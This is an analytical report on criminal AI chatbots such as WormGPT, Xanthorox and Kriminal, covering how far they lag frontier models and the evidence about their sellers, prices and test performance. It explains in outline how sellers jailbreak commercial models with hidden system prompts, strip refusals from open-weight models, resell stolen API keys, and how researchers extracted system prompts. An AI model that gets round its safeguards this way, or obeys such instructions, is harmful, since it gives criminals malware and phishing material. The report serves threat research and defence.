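# How far illicit AI tools lag the frontier, and what sets the gap

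## Illicit AI tools and the ways to measure their lag

Illicit AI tools are AI models and services that people sell, share or adapt for crime. Some are chatbots, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, that sellers advertise on hacking forums and the messaging app Telegram as free of restrictions. Others are ordinary commercial products that criminals use through stolen accounts, or models that anyone can download and alter. Criminals use these tools mostly for routine work. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by the security company Rapid7, lists uses such as drafting phishing emails, translating messages to victims, debugging code and sorting stolen data. Nearly all these tools depend on technology that others developed for lawful purposes, and many lag behind the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Researchers usually measure this lag in months but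 disagree about its length.

Defenders care about the lag because new abilities tend to appear first in models whose developers control access, and only later in models that nobody controls. In the meantime, the people who maintain software and networks can use the better model to find and fix weaknesses. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, regards this interval as preparation time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026. That is probably enough time to fix a known browser flaw, but not to replace a water plant's control system.

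The length of the lag matters to developers deciding whether to hold a model back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. Two months later Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that freely available models had closed the gap and that the dispute over such restrictions no longer mattered. That argument holds only if the gap is close to zero, or at least shorter than the time defenders need. If the gap is half a year, restricting a model still gives defenders some time.

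### What the tools are made of

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the continuations are good. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and powerful enough computers can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Developers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the models.

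Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the weights slightly, enough to teach a model the style of a company's letters or make it less likely to refuse certain requests. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a service places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It doesn't change the weights, but it can be all a seller needs to give someone else's model a new name and manner. Programs send requests to a commercial model through a channel called an API. The API key is a secret string that identifies the customer to bill, so anyone who copies it can send requests at that customer's expense.

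Developers use several safeguards to try to stop models from helping with harm. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, separates alignment, which is part of a model's training, from guardrails, which operate while people use the model. Providers also monitor accounts and ban some of them. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to answer what its safeguards should refuse. Users of open-weight models may not need a jailbreak, because monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer controls access. AISI points out that people who hold the weights can often reverse the refusal training with little effort. Developers also cannot recall weights they have released.

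### Where the model comes from

An illicit AI tool gets its abilities from a model that someone else made, so its lag depends first of all on which model that is. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) see essentially no cybercriminals with the resources or knowledge to train their own frontier model, and Rapid7 takes much the same view of the products on sale.

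The simplest illicit tool is a small open-weight model sold under a new name. The seller hosts it, adds a system prompt, perhaps fine-tunes it, and charges a subscription. Small models run on modest hardware, which keeps the seller's costs down, but they are already well behind the frontier when the buyer subscribes.

A wrapper can offer better capabilities by passing the buyer's requests to someone else's model and returning the answers. When the seller has jailbroken a commercial model for this, the service is called jailbreak-as-a-service. The model may be as new as any the public can use, but its provider can block the jailbreak or close the account, which stops the service until the seller finds a replacement. Buyers often cannot tell from the brand what they are paying for. Rapid7 found that recent products under the WormGPT name share no code with the original, and that many are basic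 wrappers around models such as xAI's Grok or Mistral's Mixtral.

Other sellers skip the interface and sell stolen or resold accounts and hijacked API keys. The buyer gets the real product while somebody else pays for the computing. The provider's safeguards stay in place, so the buyer still has to get around them or keep to requests that look harmless. However, any account the provider bans is in another person's name.

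Users with good hardware can do without a seller by running an uncensored model, which is an open-weight model altered so that it no longer refuses requests. No provider can watch them or cut them off. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how people create these models by fine-tuning, by merging (combining the weights of several models) and by compression (shrinking a model so that it needs less memory). The paper also found evidence of uncensored models inside hundreds of malicious applications, so a rebranded chatbot may well be running one. According to Cisco Talos, larger models generally give better results but need more powerful machines.

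In direct misuse, a criminal signs up for an ordinary account, without going through an underground market, and asks for a translation, a web page or a script that sorts files. None of these requests looks like a crime in isolation. Hughes and colleagues found that most adoption on the forums involved mainstream products, and that bespoke criminal tools played a small part. A user of the best public model has no model lag against the public frontier, though other factors may limit that user.

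### Three lags and one subtraction

Model lag is the time from the first frontier model to reach a level of ability until a model of that level is available to criminals. The calculation is a subtraction:

model lag = date the tool became available − date a frontier model first reached the same score

The score comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Two models seldom score the same, so the usual rule is to look for the first frontier model that scored at least as high.

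Delivered lag is the same delay measured on the service buyers receive, including the effects of refusals, bans and poor hosting. Adoption lag is the time between a capability becoming available to criminals and many of them using it effectively. An invented example shows how much the three can differ.

| Date | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Frontier model A goes on public sale | 50 |
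| 1 February | A laboratory finishes model B and keeps it in-house | 60 |
| 1 May | Model B goes on public sale | 60 |
| 1 September | An open-weight model comes out | 58 |
| 1 October | A criminal chatbot built on the open-weight model opens | 49 as sold |
| 1 March | Many criminals use models of the September level with effect | – |

The first public model to score at least 58 was B, in May, so the model lag is four months. The chatbot's customers get a score of only 49, because the seller runs a cut-down copy that often fails. Model A had already passed that score on 1 January, nine months before the chatbot opened, so the delivered lag is nine months. The adoption lag is six months, from September to March. It follows the model lag, so in this example ten months pass between the public frontier and common criminal use. The delivered lag overlaps with both and is not part of that sum.

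Small differences in score can make large differences in lag, because frontier models come out at intervals. The open-weight model's model lag would still be four months if it had scored 51, but eight months if it had scored 50, because model A would then count as the match.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the count. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) applied this subtraction to a series of releases. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither Kimi nor the Claude model that had first reached its score had changed. The first figure measures how long an open model took to match that score, while the second measures how old the best openly available level of ability had become by 3 December. The second figure grows by a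 day every day until a better open model appears.

### Which benchmark, and whose frontier

The choice of test can affect the measured lag more than any of this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a lag of roughly two months. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, a lag of roughly eight months.

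The longer figure is probably more reliable, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and included non-public tests, whose questions are much less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. But the two sets of benchmarks also cover different skills, and DeepSeek's model was uneven. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, by 97% to 92% on one of them, but scored 44% to Opus's 60% on rewriting programs in another programming language. Rewriting programs is a more useful skill than mathematics for breaking into computer networks, so an average over many subjects can be a poor measure of how useful a model is to criminals.

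Figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, show a similar pattern. On its general index, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in October on the group's cybersecurity index, though part of the difference may come from the later date and the newer models. For a task that most recent models do well, such as writing a polite email in good French, a lag of several months may make no practical difference to a fraudster.

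The lag also depends on whether the frontier means the best released model or the best finished one, because laboratories sometimes hold finished models for months before selling them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in August 2025, when OpenAI had just launched GPT-5, the company already had another model that performed at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition but was still months from release. In the invented example above, the model lag grows from four months to seven if we count from the day the laboratory finished model B. CAISI and Raschka both compare public models, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

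The best starting point depends on the purpose. Counting from the internal date measures how far criminals are behind the best technology in existence, but outsiders rarely know that date. A model that sits unused on a laboratory's server doesn't help defenders, so the more relevant measure for them is the preparation window, the time from when a capability first appears in a restricted model that at least some defenders can use to when it becomes available without safeguards.

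### The evidence and its biases

Much of the public information about illicit AI tools comes from security vendors. Their researchers follow criminal channels closely and sometimes try to buy the products, which is one of the few ways to learn anything about delivered lag. But vendors sell more protection when the threat looks large, and Hughes and colleagues warn that they have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. Rapid7 is fairly restrained and dismisses many products as short-lived rebrands, yet it calls FraudGPT a staple of the underground economy. The bias is only a tendency among vendors. When Cisco Talos, which also belongs to a vendor, tried to obtain FraudGPT, the seller supplied a login that did not work and then asked for cryptocurrency to get past the login page.

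Forum posts are closer to criminals' own accounts of what they do, and they are the main source on adoption lag. Hughes and colleagues used a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and chat messages and found little disruption from AI so far. But they say the collection represents only a particular demographic, and it covers only forums that researchers could get into. Professional fraud operations hardly appear in it. People who have found a profitable method may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply to this last objection that a working method would bring its owner status and customers, so real gains ought to leave more traces than they found. This is fairly convincing for tools that people sell openly, but much less so for groups that never post.

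AI providers can see users' requests, and their misuse reports can document particular crimes in detail. But these reports cover only the users the provider caught, who may be the careless ones, and they cannot cover open-weight models run on private machines. Providers generally do not share the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check how they chose or interpreted the cases. A fall in reported cases could mean less misuse or better concealment.

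Estimates of model lag come from capability tests, in which a laboratory gives open-weight and frontier models the same tasks. The results are cleaner than any data from the underground, but they have errors in both directions. AISI runs some of its tests on simulated company networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the results can overstate how well a model would do against a well-guarded target. But AISI did not tune the open-weight models for the tasks and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

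Correcting both errors would still not show what criminals do with the ability. Hughes and colleagues compare laboratory jailbreaks with Rowhammer, a technique that corrupts data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Attacks this complex work for well-equipped researchers but are largely absent from everyday cybercrime, where a ready-made script already suits the business and may cost less than the new technology.

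## WormGPT and the 212 services studied in 2023

WormGPT was launched in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT, and sold as a chatbot for criminals that would refuse no request. Its maker closed it six weeks later. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers 212 malicious chatbots found in 2023, including WormGPT, and reports tests of nearly all the others. The models are now several generations old and providers have since changed their safeguards, so the success rates below don't describe current tools. But few later products are documented in such detail about what buyers got for their money.

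### Six weeks on sale

WormGPT's maker called himself Last on Hack Forums, a large English-language forum with a busy trade in hacking tools. According to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, he had allegedly been working on the chatbot since February 2023. Sancho and Ciancaglini, in *Hype vs. Reality*, date his first announcement to March, and sales opened on 28 June. Baron and Wojtyla (2024), in *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?*, list the advertised features: fast replies of unlimited length, private conversations, a choice of models, and a trial version of a feature that remembered earlier parts of the chat. Most of these were ordinary for a chatbot, but WormGPT stood out by promising to help with crime, including malicious software and fraudulent emails.

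Sancho and Ciancaglini found WormGPT priced at €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private installation for €5,000. Other listings started at about €60 a month. ChatGPT was free, so buyers were paying for a tool that wouldn't refuse their requests, and perhaps for privacy.

The publicity began with a report by the email security company SlashNext, which Sivesind (2023) dates to 13 July. SlashNext's researchers had gained access to the service and asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice. In their report, which also appeared as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), they called the result "remarkably persuasive". They judged this single email by eye, and their company sells protection against such emails. Some readers who saw the email reproduced in the press thought it had all the usual warning signs. According to LevelBlue, Last advertised the day after the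 report on Exploit, a Russian-language forum with a more professional clientele. More than 100 news sites eventually covered the story.

On 8 August Krebs on Security (2023) named the maker of WormGPT. Hack Forums lets users look up a member's earlier pseudonyms, and one of them led to social media accounts in the name of Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Portugal. In an interview, Morais said that about 200 customers had paid, that other programmers had done around two thirds of the work, and that WormGPT now blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. He wanted people to see it as "uncensored" and no longer as a criminal product. Meanwhile, Last was still telling forum members that WormGPT would write malware almost no antivirus program could detect.

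Sales stopped the same day. The closing announcement gave media attention as the reason, but Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* quotes users of two forums who alleged that the whole project had been a scam, and one user whose licence had stopped working.

On 9 August, the day after WormGPT closed, a seller on another forum offered Evil-GPT for $10 as an alternative. It seems to have been the only product to appear that day. FraudGPT, which Baron and Wojtyla describe as filling the gap, was already on sale by 25 July, two weeks before the closure.

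### The age of WormGPT's model

WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. SlashNext named the model in July, and Morais told Krebs on Security that the service had used it from the start. SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026) describes a forum thread in which he had given a prospective buyer the same answer. Most of this evidence comes from the maker himself, and Lin and colleagues couldn't check it because they paid for access but never received it. Still, a seller who wanted to boast would be unlikely to claim falsely that his service ran on a two-year-old model.

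Morais also claimed to have trained the model further on a large set of data about malware that he never disclosed. A small team could fine-tune a model of this size, and Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was most likely the only real custom model on Hack Forums. Nobody outside the project has shown whether the extra training improved the model much.

The lag calculation starts with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020 in eight sizes. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, was the frontier model of its day. EleutherAI released GPT-J in June 2021, and its own comparison put the model roughly level with the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on general language tests. WormGPT, reportedly built on GPT-J, went on sale in June 2023, 37 months after OpenAI described a model of similar ability.

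| Stage | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-3 to GPT-J | May 2020 to June 2021 | 12 months |
| From GPT-J to the start of work on WormGPT | June 2021 to February 2023 | 20 months |
| From the start of work to the first sale | February to June 2023 | 5 months |

The model lag was only the first of these stages, about a year, because any criminal could have downloaded GPT-J in June 2021. The delivered lag was about three years, assuming that WormGPT performed as well as an ordinary copy of GPT-J. Neither lag is measured from GPT-4's release, because GPT-4 was far more capable than WormGPT, but it shows how much capability WormGPT's buyers were missing. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks before WormGPT went on sale.

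The result is different for programming. EleutherAI had included a good deal of computer code in GPT-J's training data. In the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, a model for writing code, OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-J 164 short programming problems. It solved about 11%, while GPT-3 solved none. On this measure, GPT-J was ahead of the general frontier model when it came out, so its level of programming ability was about two years old when WormGPT's customers started paying for it. GPT-4 solved 67% of the same problems.

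By either count, most of the delay came after the model was free to download. The most likely explanation is a lack of demand. Few people outside the field wanted a chatbot before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and Last started work about two months later. He also didn't switch to a stronger model before the launch, although copies of one, Meta's Llama, had been circulating since March 2023. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no meaningful discussion of Llama among criminals that summer.

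### The developers' admission

WormGPT's developers, in their closing announcement as quoted by Sophos, called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said that anyone could get the same results, or better ones, with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues reproduce evidently the same statement with the product's name removed. Their version adds that anyone could also run GPT-J, since the developers had said which model they used. Hughes and colleagues date the post to the second quarter of 2024, but Sophos had seen it in 2023, so somebody may have reposted it.

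The developers had a motive for saying this, because a trivial product sounds less dangerous. But Morais had told Krebs much the same while the service was still running. Earlier he had told buyers the opposite, claiming that users found WormGPT better than GPT-3.5 at correcting errors and that jailbreaks for ChatGPT were unreliable. The first claim is hard to believe of a model as weak as GPT-J. Tests by Lin and colleagues later showed that the second was largely true. With an open-weight model on the seller's own server, customers also didn't have to look for a new jailbreak whenever OpenAI blocked the old one.

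### How the researchers found 212 products

The 212 services consist of 14 that were for sale and 198 chatbots that anyone could open on public websites. Lin and colleagues call both kinds Malla, short for malicious LLM applications.

For the first group, the researchers searched nine underground markets and forums using 145 keywords related to language models, and gathered 13,353 listings dated between November 2022 and October 2023. They used GPT-4 for the first sorting and checked the rest by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a malicious chatbot, covering 14 services in total. The earliest, for CodeGPT, was dated 12 April 2023. The number of listings rose from two to twelve in July and August.

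The researchers then tried to obtain all 14 and got nine, two as free samples and seven by buying them. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT but received nothing, and the seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. The tests therefore leave out WormGPT and FraudGPT, the two most famous services of 2023.

The second group came from Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where users can build a chatbot on an existing model by adding their own instructions. Searches there returned 749 candidates. The researchers kept those with suspicious titles or descriptions and tested each one with a series of malicious requests, sending every request three times. A chatbot counted as malicious if at least one of the three answers was usable. This low threshold includes many chatbots that refused most of the time. Of the 198 chatbots that met it, 184 could produce malicious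 code, 80 could write phishing emails, and only 31 could create phishing websites.

The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT had an average of about 10,600 uses, compared with 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. Nobody knows how many of those uses were related to crime. Chatbots advertised as breaking the rules also attract people who are merely curious.

### Eight models, nearly all of them commercial

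The researchers could easily identify a service's model when the seller handed over source code or the hosting page named the model. For some of the other services, they watched the network traffic. EscapeGPT, for example, sent requests labelled with the names of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak.

It was still unclear which models three of the services used, so the researchers trained a classifier to identify a model from its writing. They sent 20 malicious requests to six candidate models, repeatedly and at different settings, and collected 15,114 answers. The classifier distinguished the six models with a precision and recall of 0.87, so it was usually right but could be wrong about a single service. Its results were consistent with the other clues.

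The researchers found eight models in all: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003; Anthropic's Claude-instant and Claude 2; and two open-weight models, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free chatbots, Claude-instant powered 14, and GPT-4 powered six. The researchers also recovered 182 different jailbreaks.

Lin and colleagues divide these models into uncensored and censored ones, and count both Davinci models as uncensored because they answered malicious requests without a jailbreak. But the Davinci models were commercial products that OpenAI controlled and ran on its own servers. Even fewer products used open-weight models. Among the 207 products they tested, the researchers found only three: two free chatbots that used Pygmalion and one paid service, FreedomGPT, that used Luna. WormGPT's use of an open-weight model was therefore unusual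 for 2023.

Most of these products therefore had a much shorter model lag than WormGPT. ChatGPT and Davinci-003 came out at the end of November 2022, so EscapeGPT and Evil-GPT, which went on sale in August 2023, offered abilities that were about nine months old. The six chatbots on GPT-4 used the best model on the market. Model lag doesn't measure how much of a model's ability reached the user.

### Prices and revenue

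Most sellers charged by the month, from $64.98 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BlackhatGPT, while a few sold access outright or by the message. Lin and colleagues compare these prices with $399 for a conventional computer worm on the same forums. The comparison makes the chatbots look like a slightly better deal than they were, because the worm was a finished product, while chatbot customers still had to make something that worked.

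The researchers also estimated WormGPT's revenue. They found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that the seller used, and counted 84 incoming payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, which they valued at $28,325. That figure is probably much too high. The payments totalled 0.241 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, worth only about $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's prices of roughly $25,000 to $30,000 per bitcoin and $1,550 to $1,900 per ether. The published total is the sum of $26,783 and $1,542, which are close to the prices of one bitcoin and one ether that autumn, so the researchers seem to have added the unit prices without multiplying by the number of coins. The lower total works out at about $130 per payment, which also fits better with the price of €109 a month that the researchers list for WormGPT.

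Even the corrected sum is uncertain. The count continues for five weeks after the closure, and some of the late payments may have come from people who, like the researchers, received nothing. But the seller may also have taken payments at other addresses. Morais had mentioned 200 customers by early August, more than twice the number of payments.

### What the products could do

The researchers took 31 test requests from the sellers' own adverts: 21 for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing websites. They put each request to every product three times. A response passed if it contained what was requested, worked in a basic sense (the code compiled, the email was easy to read, the website opened in a browser), and wasn't flagged by common detection tools. The table shows the share of all responses that passed every check.

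| Product | Model behind it | Price | Code | Emails | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | $64.98 a month | 67% | 25% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | Davinci-003 | $0.78 per 50 messages | 63% | 13% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | Davinci-003 | $10 | 52% | 27% | 13% |
| WolfGPT | Davinci-002 | $150 | 52% | 67% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | a jailbreak prompt | 10 forum tokens | 22% | 0% | 13% |
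| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | $10 per 100 messages | 21% | 13% | 0% |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | $120 a month | 19% | 0% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | a jailbreak prompt | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5, jailbroken | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |
| 125 chatbots on Poe (average) | mostly GPT-3.5 | – | 25% | 5% | 21% |
| 73 chatbots on FlowGPT (average) | mostly GPT-3.5 | – | 29% | 4% | 20% |

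Four services did fairly well at code, and three of those used a Davinci model. The fourth, EscapeGPT, had the same underlying model as XXXGPT, which came last. EscapeGPT produced code of any kind in 78% of its answers, against 14% for XXXGPT, and the most plausible reason is the difference in their jailbreaks. The weaker services on GPT-3.5 failed mainly because the model's safeguards still worked much of the time. The same was true of the free chatbots, which refused requests for a phishing website on ethical grounds in 55% of responses on Poe and 48% on FlowGPT.

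FreedomGPT failed only because its model wasn't capable enough. It complied with 90% of the requests for code, but only 21% of its responses compiled, and none of its websites worked. The model was a version of Llama 2, which Meta had released in July 2023, yet the older Davinci models performed much better. Buyers in 2023 generally had to choose between a capable model that often refused and one that complied but wrote broken code. Only the Davinci services and EscapeGPT largely avoided both problems.

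Price did not indicate how well a service performed. BadGPT cost $120 a month and Evil-GPT cost $10, but BadGPT did worse in every category except phishing websites, where the two tied.

The email figures reflect the spam filter more than the emails' persuasiveness. WolfGPT came first mainly because its emails were short, averaging 67 words against 196 for the other services, and so contained fewer of the words that the filter counts. The filter caught readable emails from several other services. The researchers tested code and websites with VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus programs, and it caught almost nothing. Most of the output that got through was malicious. Two security professionals reviewed 30 of the undetected programs and 30 of the websites and found only seven harmless ones. But passing VirusTotal doesn't prove that a program would have worked on a protected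 computer, and Lin and colleagues say that their measures don't test effectiveness.

The researchers tested whether the services' exploit code worked in two smaller experiments. They first asked the nine services for programs to exploit two known flaws in VICIdial, a software system for call centres, and tested them on a vulnerable copy. Of the 50 programs they received, 22 compiled and none worked. Many only printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a web page about it. On WebGoat, a deliberately insecure system for teaching, seven of 39 programs succeeded, all of them from XXXGPT and BadGPT, two of the worst performers in the main test. So the services could reproduce a textbook attack but couldn't adapt it to a particular product.

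In the second experiment, the researchers showed 83 people recruited online a mixture of phishing and genuine messages. The participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, against 69% of phishing emails from before the release of GPT-3.5. For websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. The chatbots' emails relied heavily on urgent demands for account details, while many of the older ones simply invited a reply or offered an attachment. The participants were suspicious in general, though, and mistook well over a third of the genuine emails for phishing. The researchers had also removed sender addresses and links, which people often use to spot a fake. Even so, the result doesn't support the claim that the tools of 2023 wrote more convincing phishing messages than criminals did by themselves.

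Lin and colleagues also used 96 free jailbreaks that still worked on GPT-3.5 to request malicious code, and measured how closely the results resembled the paid services' code. On average, each service's code was more like the jailbreaks' output than like its competitors' code. In one case, the paid and free programs were identical except for the comments. Customers had paid for something they could have got for free, as WormGPT's developers admitted about their own product.

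The researchers also looked for signs that the services had been used in real attacks. They compared the phishing material from their tests with 71 real emails and more than 36,000 real web pages from the period after ChatGPT's release, and found no close match. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, since a different request would have produced different text.

### The end of the 2023 market

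On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 as outdated, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, which depended on them, stopped working. These were three of the four services that had done well at code. The fourth, EscapeGPT, was also gone by March 2024, as was BadGPT, after their websites shut down. That left CodeGPT, MakerGPT, XXXGPT and FreedomGPT, none of which had passed more than 22% of the code tests. The researchers had reported the free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT to both websites in the autumn of 2023, but in March 2024 about 70% of those on Poe and 86% of those on FlowGPT were still available.

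Hardly anyone tried to repeat what WormGPT had done. In 2024 TrendAI's *Back to the Hype* found that criminals seemed to have given up training their own models and were jailbreaking existing ones. On the forums Hughes and colleagues studied, talk of special criminal models declined from early 2024, and talk of jailbreaks for mainstream models largely replaced it. People kept using the WormGPT name after the product ended, often for wrappers around existing models.

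## Xanthorox, Kriminal and the resale of commercial models

By the end of 2025, most sellers of criminal chatbots were renting out commercial models that they had jailbroken. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho of the security company Trend Micro report finding no home-grown model running on criminals' own servers. They attribute this to cost, since getting around a model's safeguards is far cheaper than building a rival model. Other sellers offer stolen accounts and discounted credits, and buyers have to get around the safeguards themselves.

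### Renting out someone else's model

A seller of jailbreak-as-a-service needs an account with an AI provider, a website or Telegram bot, and a hidden system prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules. The website or bot sends this prompt to the provider with every customer's message. The provider charges the seller by the amount of text, while the customer typically pays a monthly subscription in cryptocurrency. The seller doesn't have to buy hardware or train a model, so they mainly spend money on the provider's bill and time on keeping the jailbreak working.

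The provider can read all these requests and cut off the seller's access at any time. The hidden instructions may make the service easier for the provider to detect, because the same text arrives with every request. The seller also has to find customers without the provider noticing, which is difficult because those customers want malware.

### Xanthorox

Xanthorox's developer claimed to run custom-built models on dedicated servers, without using OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. If that had been true, no AI provider could have read the customers' requests or cut them off. The developer announced Xanthorox on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. It also had a public website, online documentation and a YouTube channel with tutorials. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, gives the price as $300 a month,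 or $2,500 a year for a package that added custom fine-tuning and direct contact with the developer.

The researchers tested the chatbot and soon doubted the claim. When they asked for its system prompt, the chatbot printed it, and it printed the same text on further attempts. Much of the prompt was instructions to disregard guidelines and morals, and much of the rest set up a flirtatious female persona. A seller with full control of a model has little use for a jailbreak, since anyone can download an uncensored model. When the researchers repeatedly asked which model it ran on, the chatbot named Gemini Pro. Google runs Gemini only on its own infrastructure, and its downloadable models are called Gemma.

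A chatbot's answer about which model it runs on is weak evidence, because models often get this wrong and a seller can dictate the answer. Google's own records are better evidence, and the company told Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its rules. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes Xanthorox as a combination of several commercial AI products, including Gemini, with open-source tools. By then Google had disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to the service.

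The version of Gemini is much less certain. The chatbot said its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was 72,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Sancho and colleagues inferred from this that it was Gemini 1.0 Pro, a model from December 2023. But Google described Gemini 1.0 as having a window of about 32,000 tokens, which doesn't match, and the chatbot may have made the number up.

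Xanthorox did well at programming. Sancho and colleagues gave it two tasks of the kind malware authors face, and judged the code readable, well commented and effective. It did much worse on anything that needed recent information. The interface had a switch for internet access, but turning it on produced an error. The chatbot didn't know of reasonably recent software vulnerabilities, and the researchers found no sign of an attached database or of fine-tuning on technical material. The fine-tuning seemed to serve only the jailbreak and the persona. Buyers therefore got no abilities beyond those of the underlying model, and they lacked the web search that ordinary Gemini customers have.

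Sancho and colleagues suspect that the developer left out web access deliberately, because Google would have been more likely to notice a customer browsing criminal sites. The developer also banned phishing pages and copies of bank websites, and threatened to close the accounts of customers who made them. The ban may have been for legal protection, since the terms of service refer to "prevailing laws and regulations". But a seller who depends on a provider also has a commercial reason to police customers, because one careless buyer can get the service shut down for everyone. If the developer was trying to avoid being cut off by Google, Google's monitoring was limiting what criminals could do with Xanthorox even before Google knew about the tool.

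Xanthorox stayed on sale after Google's bans. Rapid7 reproduced a price list for it in a June 2026 survey, and the security company ThreatDown, part of Malwarebytes, examined its storefront that summer for *Guardrail-Free AI Has Gone Mainstream, Fueling a New Era of Cybercrime*. According to that report, Xanthorox and three similar services, WormGPT, Kriminal and DadGPT, relied on a group of ordinary suppliers that included Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. A seller who already uses several models can drop one and continue with the others, though customers may notice a change in quality.

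### Kriminal

The economics are clearer for Kriminal, because its operators left a list of their suppliers in their website's code. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* describes a site that anyone could find through Google, with a login button, a service status page and a cryptocurrency checkout. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) covered the findings on 19 August, the day they came out. The table combines ThreatDown's price list with the features that SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* lists for each paid tier. The last column gives the price per message.

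| Tier | Monthly price | Messages | Main features | Price per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | limited | – | – |
| Agent | $12.99 | about 200 | basic chat | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | about 600 | adds web search and a coding mode | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | about 1,200 | adds image generation | 5.0 cents |
| Ghost | $99 | about 1,800 | adds four specialised agents | 5.5 cents |

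The four agents cover money flows, exploits, document analysis and false identities. Customers could also pay ten cents per message for the standard model, or buy single services, such as a report on a person for $0.55 to $0.90.

On a cybercrime site, Kriminal's operators denied selling "a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". But the code that every visitor's browser downloaded named xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats and agents. It also named OpenRouter, a company that gives programs access to many models, as the route to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. Beside each supplier's name, the code included a link to the billing page where the operators could top up their credit. When ThreatDown's researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it also named Grok and printed the hidden instructions that the service added to every request.

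The site's code lists several Grok 3 models, while the chatbot named Grok 4. The code is probably more reliable about the version, though a list on a website can fall out of date. The site also offered Anthropic's Claude for long documents, at 15 cents a message. Grok's role is well established, but Claude's is less so because the code doesn't show how the operators obtained access to it.

These prices leave the seller a comfortable margin. When xAI opened Grok 3 to outside programs in April 2025, it charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, or $5 and $25 for the fast version. If a message, with its hidden instructions and some earlier conversation, came to 2,000 tokens and the answer to 700, the exchange would cost the seller between 1.7 and 2.8 cents. A customer who used the whole monthly allowance would pay two to four times that per message, and the margin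 would be larger on customers who used less.

Kriminal appears to be a small business despite its good margin. Its home page advertised more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, figures that nobody has verified. If they are right, the average user had sent about eight messages. At ten cents each, the messages would have brought in about $1,840, although subscribers may have paid for many more than they sent. ThreatDown calls Kriminal one of the most popular tools on the criminal AI market, which, if true, suggests that the market is small.

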